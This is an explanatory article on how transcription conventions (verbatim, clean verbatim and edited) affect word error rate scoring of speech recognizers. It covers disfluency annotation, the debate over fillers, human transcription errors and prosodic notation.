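# Verbatim and Clean-Verbatim Transcripts in Speech Recognition Evaluation

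## How a recognizer is scored against a human transcript

A speech recognizer is a program that converts recorded speech to text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count transcribing speech among the earliest goals of computer language processing. People now rely on recognizers for dictation, captions, voice assistants and clinical records. To measure how well a recognizer works, evaluators run it on recordings that people have already transcribed. A scoring program then compares the recognizer's text, called the hypothesis, word by word with the human text, called the reference transcript. The usual result is a percentage called the word error rate (WER), and lower is better.

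The comparison makes sense only if the reference contains what the recognizer should have written, but it is often unclear what that is. People hesitate, repeat themselves and break off mid-word. A transcriber has to decide whether to type the "um", whether to type a repeated word twice, and whether to correct the grammar. These decisions give a transcript its style, and the rules for making them are called a transcription convention. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024; ASR is automatic speech recognition) defines style as the choices a transcriber makes where there are several reasonable ways to turn sound into spelling. This separates style from typing mistakes and mishearing, but not sharply, because, as the paper concedes, two people may disagree about whether a choice was reasonable.

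### Who writes the reference

Heuser and colleagues gathered four human transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews. Linguistic researchers wrote the first for the Corpus of Regional African American Language. They transcribed and corrected each file over several rounds and could listen to the whole recording. The other three transcripts came from two commercial firms, Rev and Amberscript, whose transcribers each heard only a section of a file. A senior transcriber could then check and improve each section.

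The style of a reference transcript sometimes depends on an option chosen when ordering it. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) started with 16 podcast episodes for which Rev had already published verbatim references. They sent the same audio back to Rev with the default settings and received transcripts lightly edited for readability. Either set could serve as the correct text in a benchmark.

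Evaluators can also use recognizers to help draft the reference they will be scored against. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) had one person read 106 written messages aloud and kept both the script and a record of what the reader actually said as references. For the second reference, a program proposed a change to the script wherever several of the recognizers being tested had output the same departure from it. One listener accepted or rejected each proposal and corrected the rest by hand. The two references differ by 453 of 10,776 words. Since a reference drafted from the recognizers' own output might favour them, Mansoor and colleagues rebuilt it eleven times, each time leaving out one recognizer's output. No recognizer's error rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points against its rebuilt reference. With stricter thresholds for proposing a change, the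 largest rise was 1.2 points. These results are reassuring, but the check cannot detect a word that the recognizers and the listener all missed.

### The word error rate

A scorer counts three kinds of difference. A substitution is a reference word with a different word in its place. A deletion is a reference word that is missing from the hypothesis, and an insertion is a hypothesis word with no counterpart in the reference. If S, D and I are the three counts and N is the number of words in the reference, then

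WER = (S + D + I) / N

Mansoor and colleagues score a whole test set by dividing the total number of errors by the total number of reference words, so a long recording counts more than a short one.

Before counting anything, the scorer has to decide which word belongs with which. It cannot simply compare first word with first word and second with second, because one extra "um" at the start would push every later word out of place and make nearly all of them wrong. Instead it looks for the alignment that needs the fewest edits, a quantity known as the Levenshtein distance. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the hypothesis. Then d(i, 0) = i, because every reference word has to go, and d(0, j) = j, because every hypothesis word has to come in. For each remaining pair of i and j the scorer takes the cheapest of three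 moves:

d(i, j) = min [ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The first move deletes a reference word, and the second inserts a hypothesis word. The third pairs the two words, with c equal to 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise. The last cell of the grid gives the total number of errors, and tracing the chosen moves back from it gives S, D and I.

Not all scoring programs give every error a weight of 1. In sclite, the scorer that the US standards institute NIST distributes, insertions and deletions have a weight of 3 and substitutions have a weight of 4. The program uses these weights only to choose the alignment and then counts each error as one, but the choice of alignment can change the score. Suppose the reference is "we open at nine today" and the hypothesis is "so yes well we open". With equal weights, the alignment with the lowest total weight is five substitutions,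 a WER of 100%. With sclite's weights, those substitutions total 20, while an alignment that matches "we open" has three insertions and three deletions, which total 18. The program therefore reports six errors over five words, a WER of 120%.

The error rate can exceed 100% because N counts only the words in the reference, while a recognizer can insert any number of extra words. If a speaker says "thank you" and the hypothesis is "thank you very much for watching", the four insertions divided by two reference words give a rate of 200%.

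The formula also gives every error the same weight. McNamara and colleagues describe the measure as a test of exact equality between strings, so a missing "um" counts as much as a wrong name. Many scorers ignore capitalization and punctuation, and some delete fillers (hesitation sounds such as "um" and "uh") before comparing. The arithmetic below assumes the scorer leaves the words unchanged.

### Verbatim, clean verbatim and edited

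A verbatim transcript contains every word and part-word the speaker produced, including disfluencies (breaks in the flow of speech such as fillers, repetitions, self-corrections and cut-off words). Under Amberscript's *Instructions for editing an audio/video file* (2020), it keeps stutters ("Sh- She is coming"), slang such as "gotta", and speech errors and their corrections, so if a speaker says "tomorrow" and then corrects it to "today", both words appear. A clean-verbatim transcript keeps the speaker's wording but omits the disfluencies. An edited transcript also changes grammar or phrasing towards standard written language. GoTranscript, another transcription firm, offers much the same three levels and rewrites for clarity and flow only in the edited one.

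Sources label transcript styles differently, so a reader has to check what each one removes. Rev's *What is Verbatim Transcription?* calls the cleaned style "non-verbatim", describes it as the most common kind, and says the transcriber should lightly edit it. In one of its side-by-side examples, the non-verbatim text omits the "um", the stammer and the words "I guess", and changes "'cause" to "because". Dropping "I guess" makes the speaker sound surer than they were. Rev's *What Does Clean Verbatim Transcription Mean?* calls cleaned text "clean verbatim" instead. It rules out any paraphrase, but its list of things to remove includes run-on sentences, which a transcriber can hardly fix without some reshaping.

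A third firm, CastingWords, uses "non-verbatim" more narrowly. According to its page *Do you transcribe verbatim?*, its transcribers omit fillers, stutters, false starts and redundancies but never paraphrase or summarize. They also do not correct grammar, according to the version of its rules on the university blog birdlab (2020). This is clean verbatim under the definitions above. Amberscript calls its own cleaned style "clean read".

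Researchers also use other names for reference transcripts. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) contrast verbatim transcripts with "intended" ones, which keep the message but remove the disfluencies, such as "I want to go" for a speaker who said "I I want to uhmm go". Mansoor and colleagues' script reference also records what the speaker meant, but it was written before anyone spoke, so no transcriber cleaned it. In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues add a legal convention, which keeps hesitation markers but tidies self-corrections. Toyin and colleagues looked through papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that scored recognizers against both verbatim and intended references. They write that research on stuttered and other atypical speech typically gives a single WER and often doesn't state the type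 of reference.

Recognizers also differ in transcription style. Among the commercial services that Mansoor and colleagues tested in autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime include fillers, repeats and false starts by default, and each has a setting that leaves them out. A style mismatch can therefore come from either the recognizer's output or the human transcript.

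### One sentence, nine scores

Suppose someone says the following, and three transcribers write it down under the three conventions:

- Verbatim (12 words): "um she she be working at the at the store on sundays"
- Clean verbatim (8 words): "she be working at the store on sundays"
- Edited (7 words): "she works at the store on sundays"

The "be" is correct grammar in African American English, where it marks a habitual action. Each text can serve once as the reference and once as the output of a recognizer that detected every word.

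| Hypothesis | Verbatim reference (12 words) | Clean-verbatim reference (8 words) | Edited reference (7 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 0% | 50% (4/8) | 86% (6/7) |
| Clean verbatim | 33% (4/12) | 0% | 29% (2/7) |
| Edited | 50% (6/12) | 25% (2/8) | 0% |

The scorer matches all eight words of the clean-verbatim reference to words in the verbatim output and counts the four extra words ("um", one "she", one "at" and one "the") as insertions. Four errors over eight reference words give an error rate of 50%. Against the edited reference, the same four words are insertions, "be" is a fifth, and "working" is a substitution for "works", which makes six errors over seven words. The clean-verbatim output doesn't contain the four disfluent words, so it has only the two verb errors against the edited reference.

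The error rate between the verbatim and clean-verbatim transcripts depends on which one is the reference, even though the same four words account for all the errors. If the clean transcript is the reference, those words are insertions and the scorer divides by 8, which gives 50%. If the verbatim transcript is the reference, they are deletions and the scorer divides by 12, which gives 33%. More generally, if a fraction p of the words in a verbatim transcript are disfluent, a perfect clean-verbatim output scores p against it, while a perfect verbatim output scores p/(1−p) against the clean reference. The difference is slight when p is 5% (5% against 5.3%), but when p is one half, the scores are 50% and 100%. Deletions alone can never take the rate past 100%, but insertions can. When more than half the words are disfluent, a verbatim output with every word right scores above 100% against the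 clean reference.

A recognizer that gets a word wrong can have a lower error rate than one that makes no mistakes. If a clean-verbatim output had "stove" where the speaker said "store", its error rate against the clean reference would be 12.5%, one error in eight, while the flawless verbatim output would still be at 50%. Averaging over references of all three styles doesn't fix this. The rows of the table average about 45%, 21% and 25%, so the clean-verbatim output would have the lowest average only because its style lies between the other two.

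The example has many disfluencies for one short sentence, and real differences are smaller. On Mansoor and colleagues' recordings from a quiet room, Gemini's default output scored 6.9% against the script and its cleaned output scored 3.9%. Against the record of what the reader actually said, the order reversed, with 3.7% for the default output and 4.6% for the cleaned output. Only the first gap is reliable. The second could be due to chance, and it changed sign when the researchers required more agreement among the recognizers before accepting a change to the script. In Choi and colleagues' study, one recognizer's output scored from 9.81% to 17.38%, depending on which of three conventions the reference followed.

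### The argument from linguistics

Linguists were writing about the choices in transcripts long before this dispute over benchmarks. Elinor Ochs, who studied how children learn to talk, argued in *Transcription as Theory* (1979) that transcription is "a selective process reflecting theoretical goals and definitions". Davidson (2009), in *Transcription*, reviewed the next thirty years of literature and found that no one had refuted the claim. Ochs did not consider selection a defect, since a transcript with everything in it would be hard to read and might hide what the researcher was looking for. Edwards makes a similar point about discourse research, where the transcriber even has to decide how long a "short" pause is.

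In *The politics of transcription*, Bucholtz (2000) distinguishes deciding what to write down from deciding how to write it, and argues that "all transcripts take sides". In a California police interrogation she examines, a suspect offered to confess in return for a kiss from his fiancée, who was also in custody. In the police transcript, the officer agrees, and an unintelligible stretch follows. Bucholtz, listening to a poor copy of the tape, heard the suspect ask for a promise and the officer answer "Not before we talk", which makes the officer appear to be bargaining rather than being kind. She includes her own transcript in her claim about taking sides. She was working for the defence, and she kept police wording she disagreed with where it did the client no harm.

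Bucholtz's terms can mislead readers from speech recognition. She calls a transcript "naturalized" if it follows the norms of writing and "denaturalized" if it retains the "ums" and "ers". Davidson notes that Oliver and colleagues (2005) use "naturalism" in nearly the opposite way, for transcripts with as much spoken detail as possible.

Choi and colleagues apply the argument to recognizers and deny that there is one true transcription for conventions to approximate. This makes little difference for much of any recording. In the example sentence, the three conventions agree on six of the twelve spoken words ("she", "at", "the", "store", "on", "sundays") and differ on the other six. Whether "um" belongs in the reference depends on the purpose of the transcript, but "stove" for "store" is an error under all three conventions.

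## Fillers, repetitions and self-corrections

To turn the verbatim version of the sentence about the store into the clean one, a transcriber has to find where each disfluency begins and ends and decide what to drop. This is easy for "um she she", but harder when a speaker changes the wording halfway through, and harder still with phrases such as "you know", which can be either filler or part of the message.

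### The parts of a disfluency

Elizabeth Shriberg's 1994 Berkeley dissertation divided a disfluency into parts that an annotator can find in the words themselves. Meteer and Taylor's *Dysfluency Annotation Stylebook for the Switchboard Corpus* (1995) turned this scheme into rules for annotating Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations between strangers. It illustrates the scheme with the sentence "Show me flights from Boston on uh from Denver on Monday".

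- The reparandum is the stretch that the speaker goes on to replace, here "from Boston on".
- The interruption point is where the speaker breaks off, just after that "on". It contains no words.
- The interregnum is whatever comes between the break and the correction, here "uh". It can also be a phrase such as "I mean" or "sorry", and it is often empty.
- The repair is the correction, "from Denver on".

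In the stylebook's notation, square brackets enclose the whole disfluency, a plus sign marks the interruption point, and curly brackets with an F hold a filler:

Show me flights [ from Boston on + {F uh} from Denver on ] Monday

An annotator cleans the sentence by deleting the filler and everything between the opening bracket and the plus sign. This reduces the eleven words to seven, "Show me flights from Denver on Monday". If the cleaned sentence is the reference, a recognizer that correctly outputs all eleven words has four insertions and a WER of 57%. Only one of the insertions is a filler, so the WER would still be 43% if the scorer ignored "uh".

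Meteer and Taylor classify disfluencies by comparing the words on either side of the plus sign. A speaker may repeat them ("I, I"), repeat them with a change ("why didn't he, why didn't she"), or replace one word with another that has the same role in the sentence. These categories don't cover why the speaker broke off. In a later article, *To errr is human*, Shriberg explains that the cause or function of a disfluency is difficult or impossible to determine. She also reports rates of under one disfluency per hundred words when people give constrained commands to a computer, and between five and ten in natural conversation. The choice between verbatim and clean verbatim therefore matters little for a test set of voice commands but a good deal for one of phone calls.

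Disfluencies can also sit inside one another. In "I liked, uh, I, I liked it a lot", the speaker stumbles over "I" while repeating "I liked":

[ I liked, + {F uh,} [ I, + I ] liked ] it a lot

The annotator resolves the inner repetition first and then the outer one, which leaves "I liked it a lot". If a speaker abandons a sentence and starts a different one, as in "The rec-, we live in Plano", the stylebook treats the abandoned part as an incomplete sentence. It does not put that part in square brackets, so a program that deletes only bracketed material would leave it in.

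Besides fillers, the stylebook has labels for editing terms ("I mean"), discourse markers ("you know", "well"), conjunctions that open a new sentence, and asides. Its sample of cleaned dialogue omits much of this material. One speaker says of a dog, "and, uh, if I catch him I call him and he comes back". The cleaned version splits this into two sentences and drops both uses of "and". This goes further than most clean-verbatim rules, and Meteer and Taylor offer it only to indicate what could be done.

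Some of these labels proved hard to apply. The annotators were "basically unable" to tell "so" the discourse marker from "so" the conjunction, and they gave up marking "actually" partway through the project. "Like" is a worse problem because the decision can change the meaning. In "They're like bermuda shorts", the shorts only resemble bermudas, while in "They're, like, bermuda shorts" they are bermudas. Where neither the context nor the commas settled it, annotators counted the word as a discourse marker only if the speaker often used it that way, so "like" could be removed from one speaker's sentence and kept in another speaker's identical sentence.

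Even when a disfluency is analyzed correctly, deleting it can remove something the reader needs. One Switchboard speaker says "her, her husband's name is, his last name is Weight". Removing the reparandum leaves "his last name is Weight", and the reader has to look for the husband in an earlier turn. Another speaker says "those satellites, you know, or not satellites, but the spaceflights could really spy". The stylebook labels the correction an aside. Deleting it along with "you know" would leave the speaker claiming that the satellites could spy, which the speaker had just taken back.

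### What the written guidelines keep

Most transcribers work from a guideline on what to type and never see this notation. TalkBank's *CallHome* gives the rules for a collection of phone calls, mostly between relatives and friends. Its transcribers put a percent sign before hesitation sounds, which they choose from a fixed list, and a hyphen where a word breaks off. ISIP's *Transcription Conventions* gives the rules a Mississippi State University research group used to correct the Switchboard transcripts in the late 1990s and after. DBF's *Clean Verbatim* is a guide for commercial transcribers of legal proceedings. The table compares these with the two Rev styles described earlier.

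| Feature | CallHome | Revised Switchboard | Rev verbatim | Rev non-verbatim | DBF clean verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | Kept and flagged: %um | Kept, with several tags | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Repeated words | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped as stammering | Dropped within a false start |
| Cut-off words | Kept: absolu- | Kept and completed: w[ent]- | Kept | Dropped as stammering | Dropped within a false start |
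| False starts | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| "You know" | Kept | Kept | Kept | May go, as "I guess" does in one example | Dropped if a nonessential lead-in |

Both research conventions keep cut-off words but write them differently. CallHome transcribers type only the part the speaker said. The revised Switchboard transcripts also include the transcriber's guess at the rest of the word, in brackets. ISIP's *Transcription Problems* gives a real example, "yeah you n[eed]- you n[eed]- I think you need", where the guess is easy because the speaker eventually says the whole word. For mispronunciations, ISIP's transcribers typed both what they heard and what the speaker meant, as in "[splace/space]", while CallHome's used the ordinary spelling between plus signs.

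Under DBF's guide, the style also depends on who is talking. Transcribers type everything a witness says but clean up other speakers, except in phone calls, interviews and body-camera recordings, where they use full verbatim for everyone. If one person talks over another with only fillers or false starts, transcribers remove those words and do not mark the overlap. Parrot's *Clean Verbatim* has the same rules but also tells transcribers to search the document for common fillers and lead-ins before submitting it. They still have to decide which uses of a word such as "like" are fillers.

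A transcriber can also keep the disfluencies and label them. Happy Scribe's *Verbatim tagging* lists separate tags for filler words, false starts and stutters. A program can produce either a verbatim or a clean version from a transcript labeled this way. Restoring the disfluencies to a clean transcript requires the audio, because the transcript does not show where they were.

### The deletable part

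The US defence research agency DARPA took up disfluency labelling in its EARS program, which aimed to make speech-to-text output more useful. From 2003 it had annotators mark the structure of conversations and news broadcasts. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which did much of this annotation, describes the goal as "maximally readable" transcripts. A recognizer would output the words as spoken, and a second program would find the sentence boundaries and flag the fillers and disfluencies that a reader might want to hide.

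The first version of the annotation task drew heavily on the Switchboard stylebook. *Structural Metadata Annotation* (Strassel, Kolář and colleagues, 2005) reports that annotators in a pilot were too inconsistent on many of the distinctions. The consortium dropped some of them and simplified others until people without linguistic training could do the work reasonably consistently. In the simpler task, annotators mark only the "deletable region" of a disfluency, which is the reparandum. In the flight request, that is "from Boston on", and "uh" gets its own label as a filler. If several disfluencies run together, annotators mark a single stretch from the start of the first to the last interruption point. They no longer mark where the correction ends, so the annotation does not record that "Denver" replaced "Boston". Readers can still get the clean sentence, but researchers studying how people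 correct themselves lose information they need.

Strassel and colleagues define fillers as words that do not change the propositional content of the surrounding material. In English, a program could tag the common ones before a person reviewed them. This was risky in Levantine Arabic because the Lebanese filler "eh" and the Jordanian filler "ah" can also mean "yes", so the Arabic task needed a manual check. Repetitions were difficult to annotate in Chinese because it is often unclear what counts as a word, and a speaker may repeat one syllable of a longer word. The Czech team treated "uh"-like sounds as noises rather than words and distinguished only two of them.

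### Whether "uh" and "um" carry meaning

Linguists and psychologists still dispute whether "um" is a word or a noise like a cough, and the Czech decision is one answer. A transcriber who leaves out "um" has omitted something the speaker said only if it is a word.

Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, argue that "uh" and "um" are English words, interjections like "oh" or "well". They contrast this with two older views. One is that fillers are involuntary symptoms of trouble in speaking. The other is that they are signals but not words, like clearing one's throat, and its proponents usually take the message to be "don't interrupt me". In Clark and Fox Tree's account, speakers say "uh" to announce the start of what they expect to be a minor delay and "um" to announce a major one, and listeners infer the rest from context, such as whether the speaker is looking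 for a name or inviting someone else to supply it.

Their main evidence comes from 170,000 words of British conversation, mostly between academics who did not know they were being recorded. Speakers delayed further after 61% of their "um"s and 29% of their "uh"s. The pauses after "um" were also longer, at 0.68 units compared with 0.25 after "uh", where the unit is based on the speaker's own rhythm. "Um" was also followed by more pauses in answering machine messages, where nobody could interrupt, which counts against the idea that speakers use fillers only to keep their turn. In an earlier experiment by Smith and Clark, 25 students each answered 40 factual questions. When a student began with "um", the answer came an average of 8.83 seconds after the question, compared with 2.65 seconds for "uh" and 2.23 seconds for no filler. A clean transcript would show the same one-word answer in all three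 cases.

Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal replied in 2005 with measurements from six interviews with Hillary Clinton. They found that most of the fillers had no silence after them, and that the pauses after "uh" and "um" overlapped so much in length that a listener could not have used the fillers to predict anything. They attributed much of the disagreement to method, since Clark and Fox Tree had relied on coders who judged pauses by ear. Mark Liberman, in *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* (2014), ran the comparison on the revised Switchboard transcripts, which have about 23 times as many fillers as the British conversations. Silence followed 74% of the "um"s but only about half of the "uh"s. When there was a pause, however, it was nearly the same length after either filler. Liberman thought this supported O'Connell and Kowal's argument about duration, but still thought the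 two fillers probably have somewhat different functions.

Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um* (2014), answered that their critics had confused delay with silence, since the filler is itself part of the delay and "um" takes longer to say than "uh". They also reanalysed the Clinton data and found average silences of 420 milliseconds after "um" and 340 after "uh", a statistically significant difference. More convincingly, they objected that Liberman had not separated silences between clauses, where one second is ordinary, from silences within clauses, where it is disruptive. In the British data, speakers marked 4% of the shortest silences within clauses with "um" and 21% of the longest, while the share marked with "uh" rose only from 4% to 10%. These figures support a difference between the fillers, but speakers used neither one to mark more than two thirds of their longest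 silences within clauses.

Other critics accept that fillers affect listeners but doubt that speakers intend them to. Corley and Stewart (2008) concluded that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitations but that there is little evidence that speakers produce them on purpose. Finlayson and Corley (2012) found people no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue, which counts against the view that disfluencies are messages to a partner. Clark and Fox Tree respond that evidence from listeners can never settle what speakers intend, and point to pronunciation instead. Before "uh", speakers change "the" to "thee" and join the two words as "thee-yuh", so they must have planned the "uh" before they began the "the". This is good evidence that speakers plan those fillers, but it does not show that every "uh" announces a delay. *Fluent "disfluencies" again*, a post on the linguistics blog Language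 Log, describes a 180-millisecond "uh" in a press briefing, with no pause after it. It was too short to signal much of a delay, and it came at the start of a phrase, where the speaker could hardly have been using it to hold the floor.

In *Some other uhms* (2010), the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff also leaves open whether "uh" is a word. Transcribers can choose a convention without settling this question, because "uh" can be informative to a listener even if it is only an involuntary symptom. But the dispute weakens one common justification for clean verbatim, that fillers are noise and removing them loses no information.

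### What transcribers type in practice

Transcribers do not always manage to follow the guidelines for what a transcript should contain. The Linguistic Data Consortium could see this in its own work because it used two methods. In careful transcription, people go over a recording several times in segments of about five seconds, and senior staff check the result. In quick transcription, one person makes a single pass over automatically cut segments, aiming to get the words right.

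Glenn and Strassel (2006), in *Linguistic Resources for Meeting Speech Recognition*, compared quick and careful transcripts of an hour of recorded meetings. Quick transcribers worked about ten times faster, but they sometimes typed "and" where the careful transcript has "um", and they missed or misheard some restarts. A speaker who said "I've usually -- I don't know" became, in the quick version, "I ((officially)) I don't know", with double brackets to mark a guess. In other passages, quick transcribers kept fillers, repetitions and restarts much as the careful ones did, typing "the me- the meeting meeting" and "I- is that due to uh". Quick transcripts are therefore inconsistently verbatim, and a missing "um" may mean that the speaker didn't say one or that the transcriber left it out in haste.

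*Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) followed with a larger comparison across three languages and five genres, and found that transcribers agreed more on planned speech than on spontaneous speech. For about 76,000 words of English telephone conversation, transcribers' disagreement was 4.1% to 4.5% with careful transcription and 9.6% with quick transcription. These figures and the breakdown of the disagreements come from a summary in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019). In the careful transcripts, 95% of the discrepancies were "judgment calls" over contractions, disfluencies, or fast or difficult speech, where either transcriber could defend the choice. In the quick transcripts, disfluent stretches were by far the biggest source of disagreement in every language studied.

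To find out which words transcribers get wrong, Zayats and colleagues compared two transcriptions of Switchboard across 1.3 million words. One was an earlier transcription with disfluencies marked by hand, and the other was ISIP's corrected version, which they treated as the truth. The earlier transcribers had missed 4.7% of the words in the corrected version, and 3.2% of the words they typed were not in it. Over 80% of those wrongly typed words were mishearings of something the speaker did say. Setting such substitutions aside, transcribers were four times as likely to leave a word out as to invent one. The invented words were often small grammatical repairs that nobody had asked for, as in "she had to be put in [a] nursing home", where the speaker never said "a".

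The more common an ordinary word was, the more often transcribers missed it. They made more errors on fillers, interjections and listener responses such as "uh-huh" than the frequency of those words predicted. Of the 22 most common words of this kind, 10 were clear outliers, compared with two function words (words such as "the" or "of") and four content words. Transcribers seldom missed "um" and almost never typed one that wasn't there, but they made both kinds of error with "uh". Zayats and colleagues suggest that people are not consciously aware of such sounds and need practice to write them down. They cite earlier work showing that transcribers who had done only a few conversations made many more errors on "um" and "uh" than experienced ones.

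The finding about "um" is hard to reconcile with two published counts. Clark and Fox Tree found 12,558 "um"s in their version of Switchboard, and Liberman found 21,076 in the corrected one. Their counts of "uh" are close, at 67,065 and 68,991. The versions may differ in other ways, but a gap that large is a reason for caution about any filler count from a single transcript.

To measure the effect of disfluency, Zayats and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

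PMI(x, c) = log [ P(x | c) / P(x) ]

Here P(x) is the share of all words that fall in a given kind of region x, such as the reparandum of a repetition, and P(x | c) is the share among words with error type c. A value of zero means that the error is no more common there than elsewhere. For words that transcribers left out entirely, the value was 0.70 in the reparandum of a self-correction and 0.61 in that of a repetition, against −0.19 in fluent speech. So people are especially likely to miss the words that a clean-verbatim transcriber would delete on purpose. They may still notice that something went wrong, as when a transcriber hears the repetition in "I I I" but miscounts and types "I I". In another case, the speaker said "also the whole the whole thing", but the earlier transcript has "also the whole whole thing", which has a repetition but the wrong one. In a hand-checked sample of 453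 sentences, the earlier annotation had only 72% of the interruption points.

Not all of these differences are mistakes. The corrected version has about two and a half times as many cut-off words, partly because ISIP told its transcribers to include a fragment even if they could not tell what the speaker had meant to say. ISIP also allowed spellings such as "naw" and "gonna", where "no" and "going to" had been preferred under the older rules. These changes make it hard to say how inaccurate the old transcripts were. In a 1998 progress report, ISIP put their error rate at 8%, while Zayats and colleagues, who left out some differences of convention, arrived at 5%. They add that some errors had already been corrected in the version they used.

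Recognizers make a different mix of errors. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, compared professional transcripts with the output of a Microsoft recognizer that had matched human transcribers on WER. They used 20 conversations from Switchboard and 20 from CallHome. The totals were nearly equal:

| | Human WER | Recognizer WER |
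|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| CallHome | 14.0% | 12.9% |

The human transcribers' errors were mostly omissions, while the recognizer more often substituted a wrong word. The recognizer made 31% fewer deletions than the transcribers on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome. The difference was largest for what Mansfield and colleagues call conversational words, which include fillers, discourse markers and listener responses. People missed 8% of these in Switchboard and over 13% in CallHome, and they were 3.5 times as likely as the recognizer to miss a hesitation or listener response that stood alone. When people added a word, it was typically an "a" or "the" that made the sentence more grammatical, as Zayats and colleagues also found in the old Switchboard transcripts. The recognizer's additions more often came from misrecognized words, such as "jazz exercise" for "jazzercise".

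The scoring did not penalize missing word fragments and treated different hesitation sounds as equivalent, so the gap can't come from people spelling "uh" as "um". The transcripts don't show whether people failed to hear these words or chose not to type them. Mansfield and colleagues suggest that transcribers faced with unclear audio may have left words out to save effort, and someone used to producing clean text might omit an "uh" from habit. The recognizer's low deletion rate is also partly due to its training on 2,000 hours of telephone conversation, and a product built to output clean text would delete far more. Although the error totals were similar, the recognizer's errors were more likely to mislead a reader about the topic of a call, since on CallHome it misrecognized 80% more content words than the people did.

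## Intonation, laughter and "mm-hm"

A verbatim transcript can include every word, filler and cut-off word and still omit features of speech that have no ordinary spelling, such as the rise and fall of the voice, the stress on a word, the length of a pause or a vowel, two people talking at once, or a whisper. Linguists use the word prosody for the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech. The transcript can also omit vocal sounds that are not words, such as laughs, sighs and audible breaths, which linguists call paralinguistic.

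The words "you're coming" are a statement if the pitch falls at the end and a question if it rises. Only the pitch marks the question, whereas in "are you coming" the word order would show it too. A transcriber may type a question mark, but punctuation is not always a reliable record of intonation. CallHome's transcribers, for example, could add whatever punctuation they thought would help a reader. The question mark also doesn't affect the score if evaluators delete punctuation first, as Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) did in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*. Under that rule, a recognizer that transcribes the question as "You're coming." has a WER of 0%.

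Stress can also change the message. A speaker who says "*she* paid for it" is emphasizing who paid, while one who says "she *paid* for it" is denying that she got it free. The scorer receives the same four words in both cases.

### Writing down how people talk

Conversation analysts study how people take turns, interrupt and respond, so they need a record of intonation, laughter and "mm-hm". Most use a notation that Gail Jefferson developed. Jefferson did not think transcription was much of a subject. "You might as well talk about typewriting," she writes in *Glossary of transcript symbols with an introduction* (2004), though she allows that older transcripts may be worth discussing. In a 1964 transcript, Harvey Sacks used colloquial spellings such as "geta buck thirty five" but recorded little besides the words.

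Jefferson's notation uses punctuation to show how speech sounds. A full stop marks falling pitch and a question mark rising pitch, whatever the grammar, so "are you coming" can end in a full stop. A colon shows that the sound before it is lengthened, and a number in round brackets gives the length of a silence in seconds. Square brackets mark overlapping talk, and underlining marks stress. FutureLearn's *Jefferson transcription symbols* also lists "heh heh" for laughter, "sto(h)p i(h)t" for laughter inside words, and later additions for crying, including separate symbols for wet and snorty sniffs.

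Even specialists don't all use the symbols in the same way. In FutureLearn's list, arrows pointing inward around a phrase mean faster talk, and outward arrows are occasionally used for slower talk. *Appendix Transcription Symbols*, a legend adapted from Jefferson's system, uses outward arrows for faster talk. Some analysts also transcribe visible actions. In *Jeffersonian Transcription Conventions*, Clift, Kendrick and colleagues (2024) describe Lorenza Mondada's practice of giving these actions their own lines, with the person's label in lower case.

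Brian MacWhinney designed the CHAT transcription format for an archive of children's speech, and researchers now also use it for speakers with aphasia and other clinical groups. It is meant for computer analysis as well as reading. Each utterance starts with a speaker code and ends with a mark for its type. An ampersand precedes fillers and sounds such as laughs so that a program counting a child's words can skip them.

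Suppose that after a silence of 0.8 seconds a speaker called Bea draws out the word "so", says "you're coming" with a rising pitch, and laughs. The line looks like this in four styles:

| Style | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Plain verbatim | `so you're coming` |
| Jefferson | `(0.8) so:: you're coming? heh heh` |
| CHAT | `*BEA: (0.8) so: you're coming &=laughs ?` |
| CallHome | `B: so you're coming? {laugh}` |

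The Jefferson version records the most about Bea's voice, but it would make a poor reference transcript. A scorer that splits it at spaces finds six items. If a recognizer outputs "so you're coming", only "you're" matches exactly, and the WER is 83%.

As a compromise, the CallHome rules have transcribers put sounds the talker makes in curly brackets, such as {laugh}, {breath}, {cough} and {sneeze}, but forbid spellings such as "ooooh" for a lengthened sound. Transcribers can add a comment that the previous word was lengthened, but this is optional, so a researcher can't infer from a missing comment that a word wasn't lengthened. The transcript doesn't mark where people on the two ends of the line talk at once, so a reader has to work that out from the start and end times of the turns.

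A ban on "ooooh" makes sense for speech recognition, because a recognizer would otherwise have to learn many spellings of one word. The University of Rochester's *Transcribing Dialogs, Including Non-words*, the rules for a set of recorded planning dialogues, warns that a drawn-out "um" may tempt transcribers to type "ummm". They have to type "um", but they also mark the time at which each word, breath and noticeable silence ends, so a researcher can still measure how long the "um" lasted. The rules preserve less information about laughter, since transcribers can tag it only where it does not overlap the speaker's own words. If someone laughs all the way through a sentence, the transcript does not show it.

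### Yes, no and "uh"

"Mm-hm" and "uh-huh" usually mean yes, "uh-uh" means no, and "uh" is a filler. "Uh-huh" has a puff of breath between its two vowels and "uh-uh" has a catch in the throat, a difference that poor audio can easily hide. The spellings are just as similar. LaBB-CAT's *Transcription Guidelines*, written for users of a program that stores and searches speech recordings, give the forms in SALT, another transcription system, as "uhhuh" for yes and "uhuh" for no, so leaving out one "h" reverses the meaning. The guidelines also recommend "mmm" with three m's as a filler, because software that looks up "mm" in a pronunciation dictionary may take it for "millimeter".

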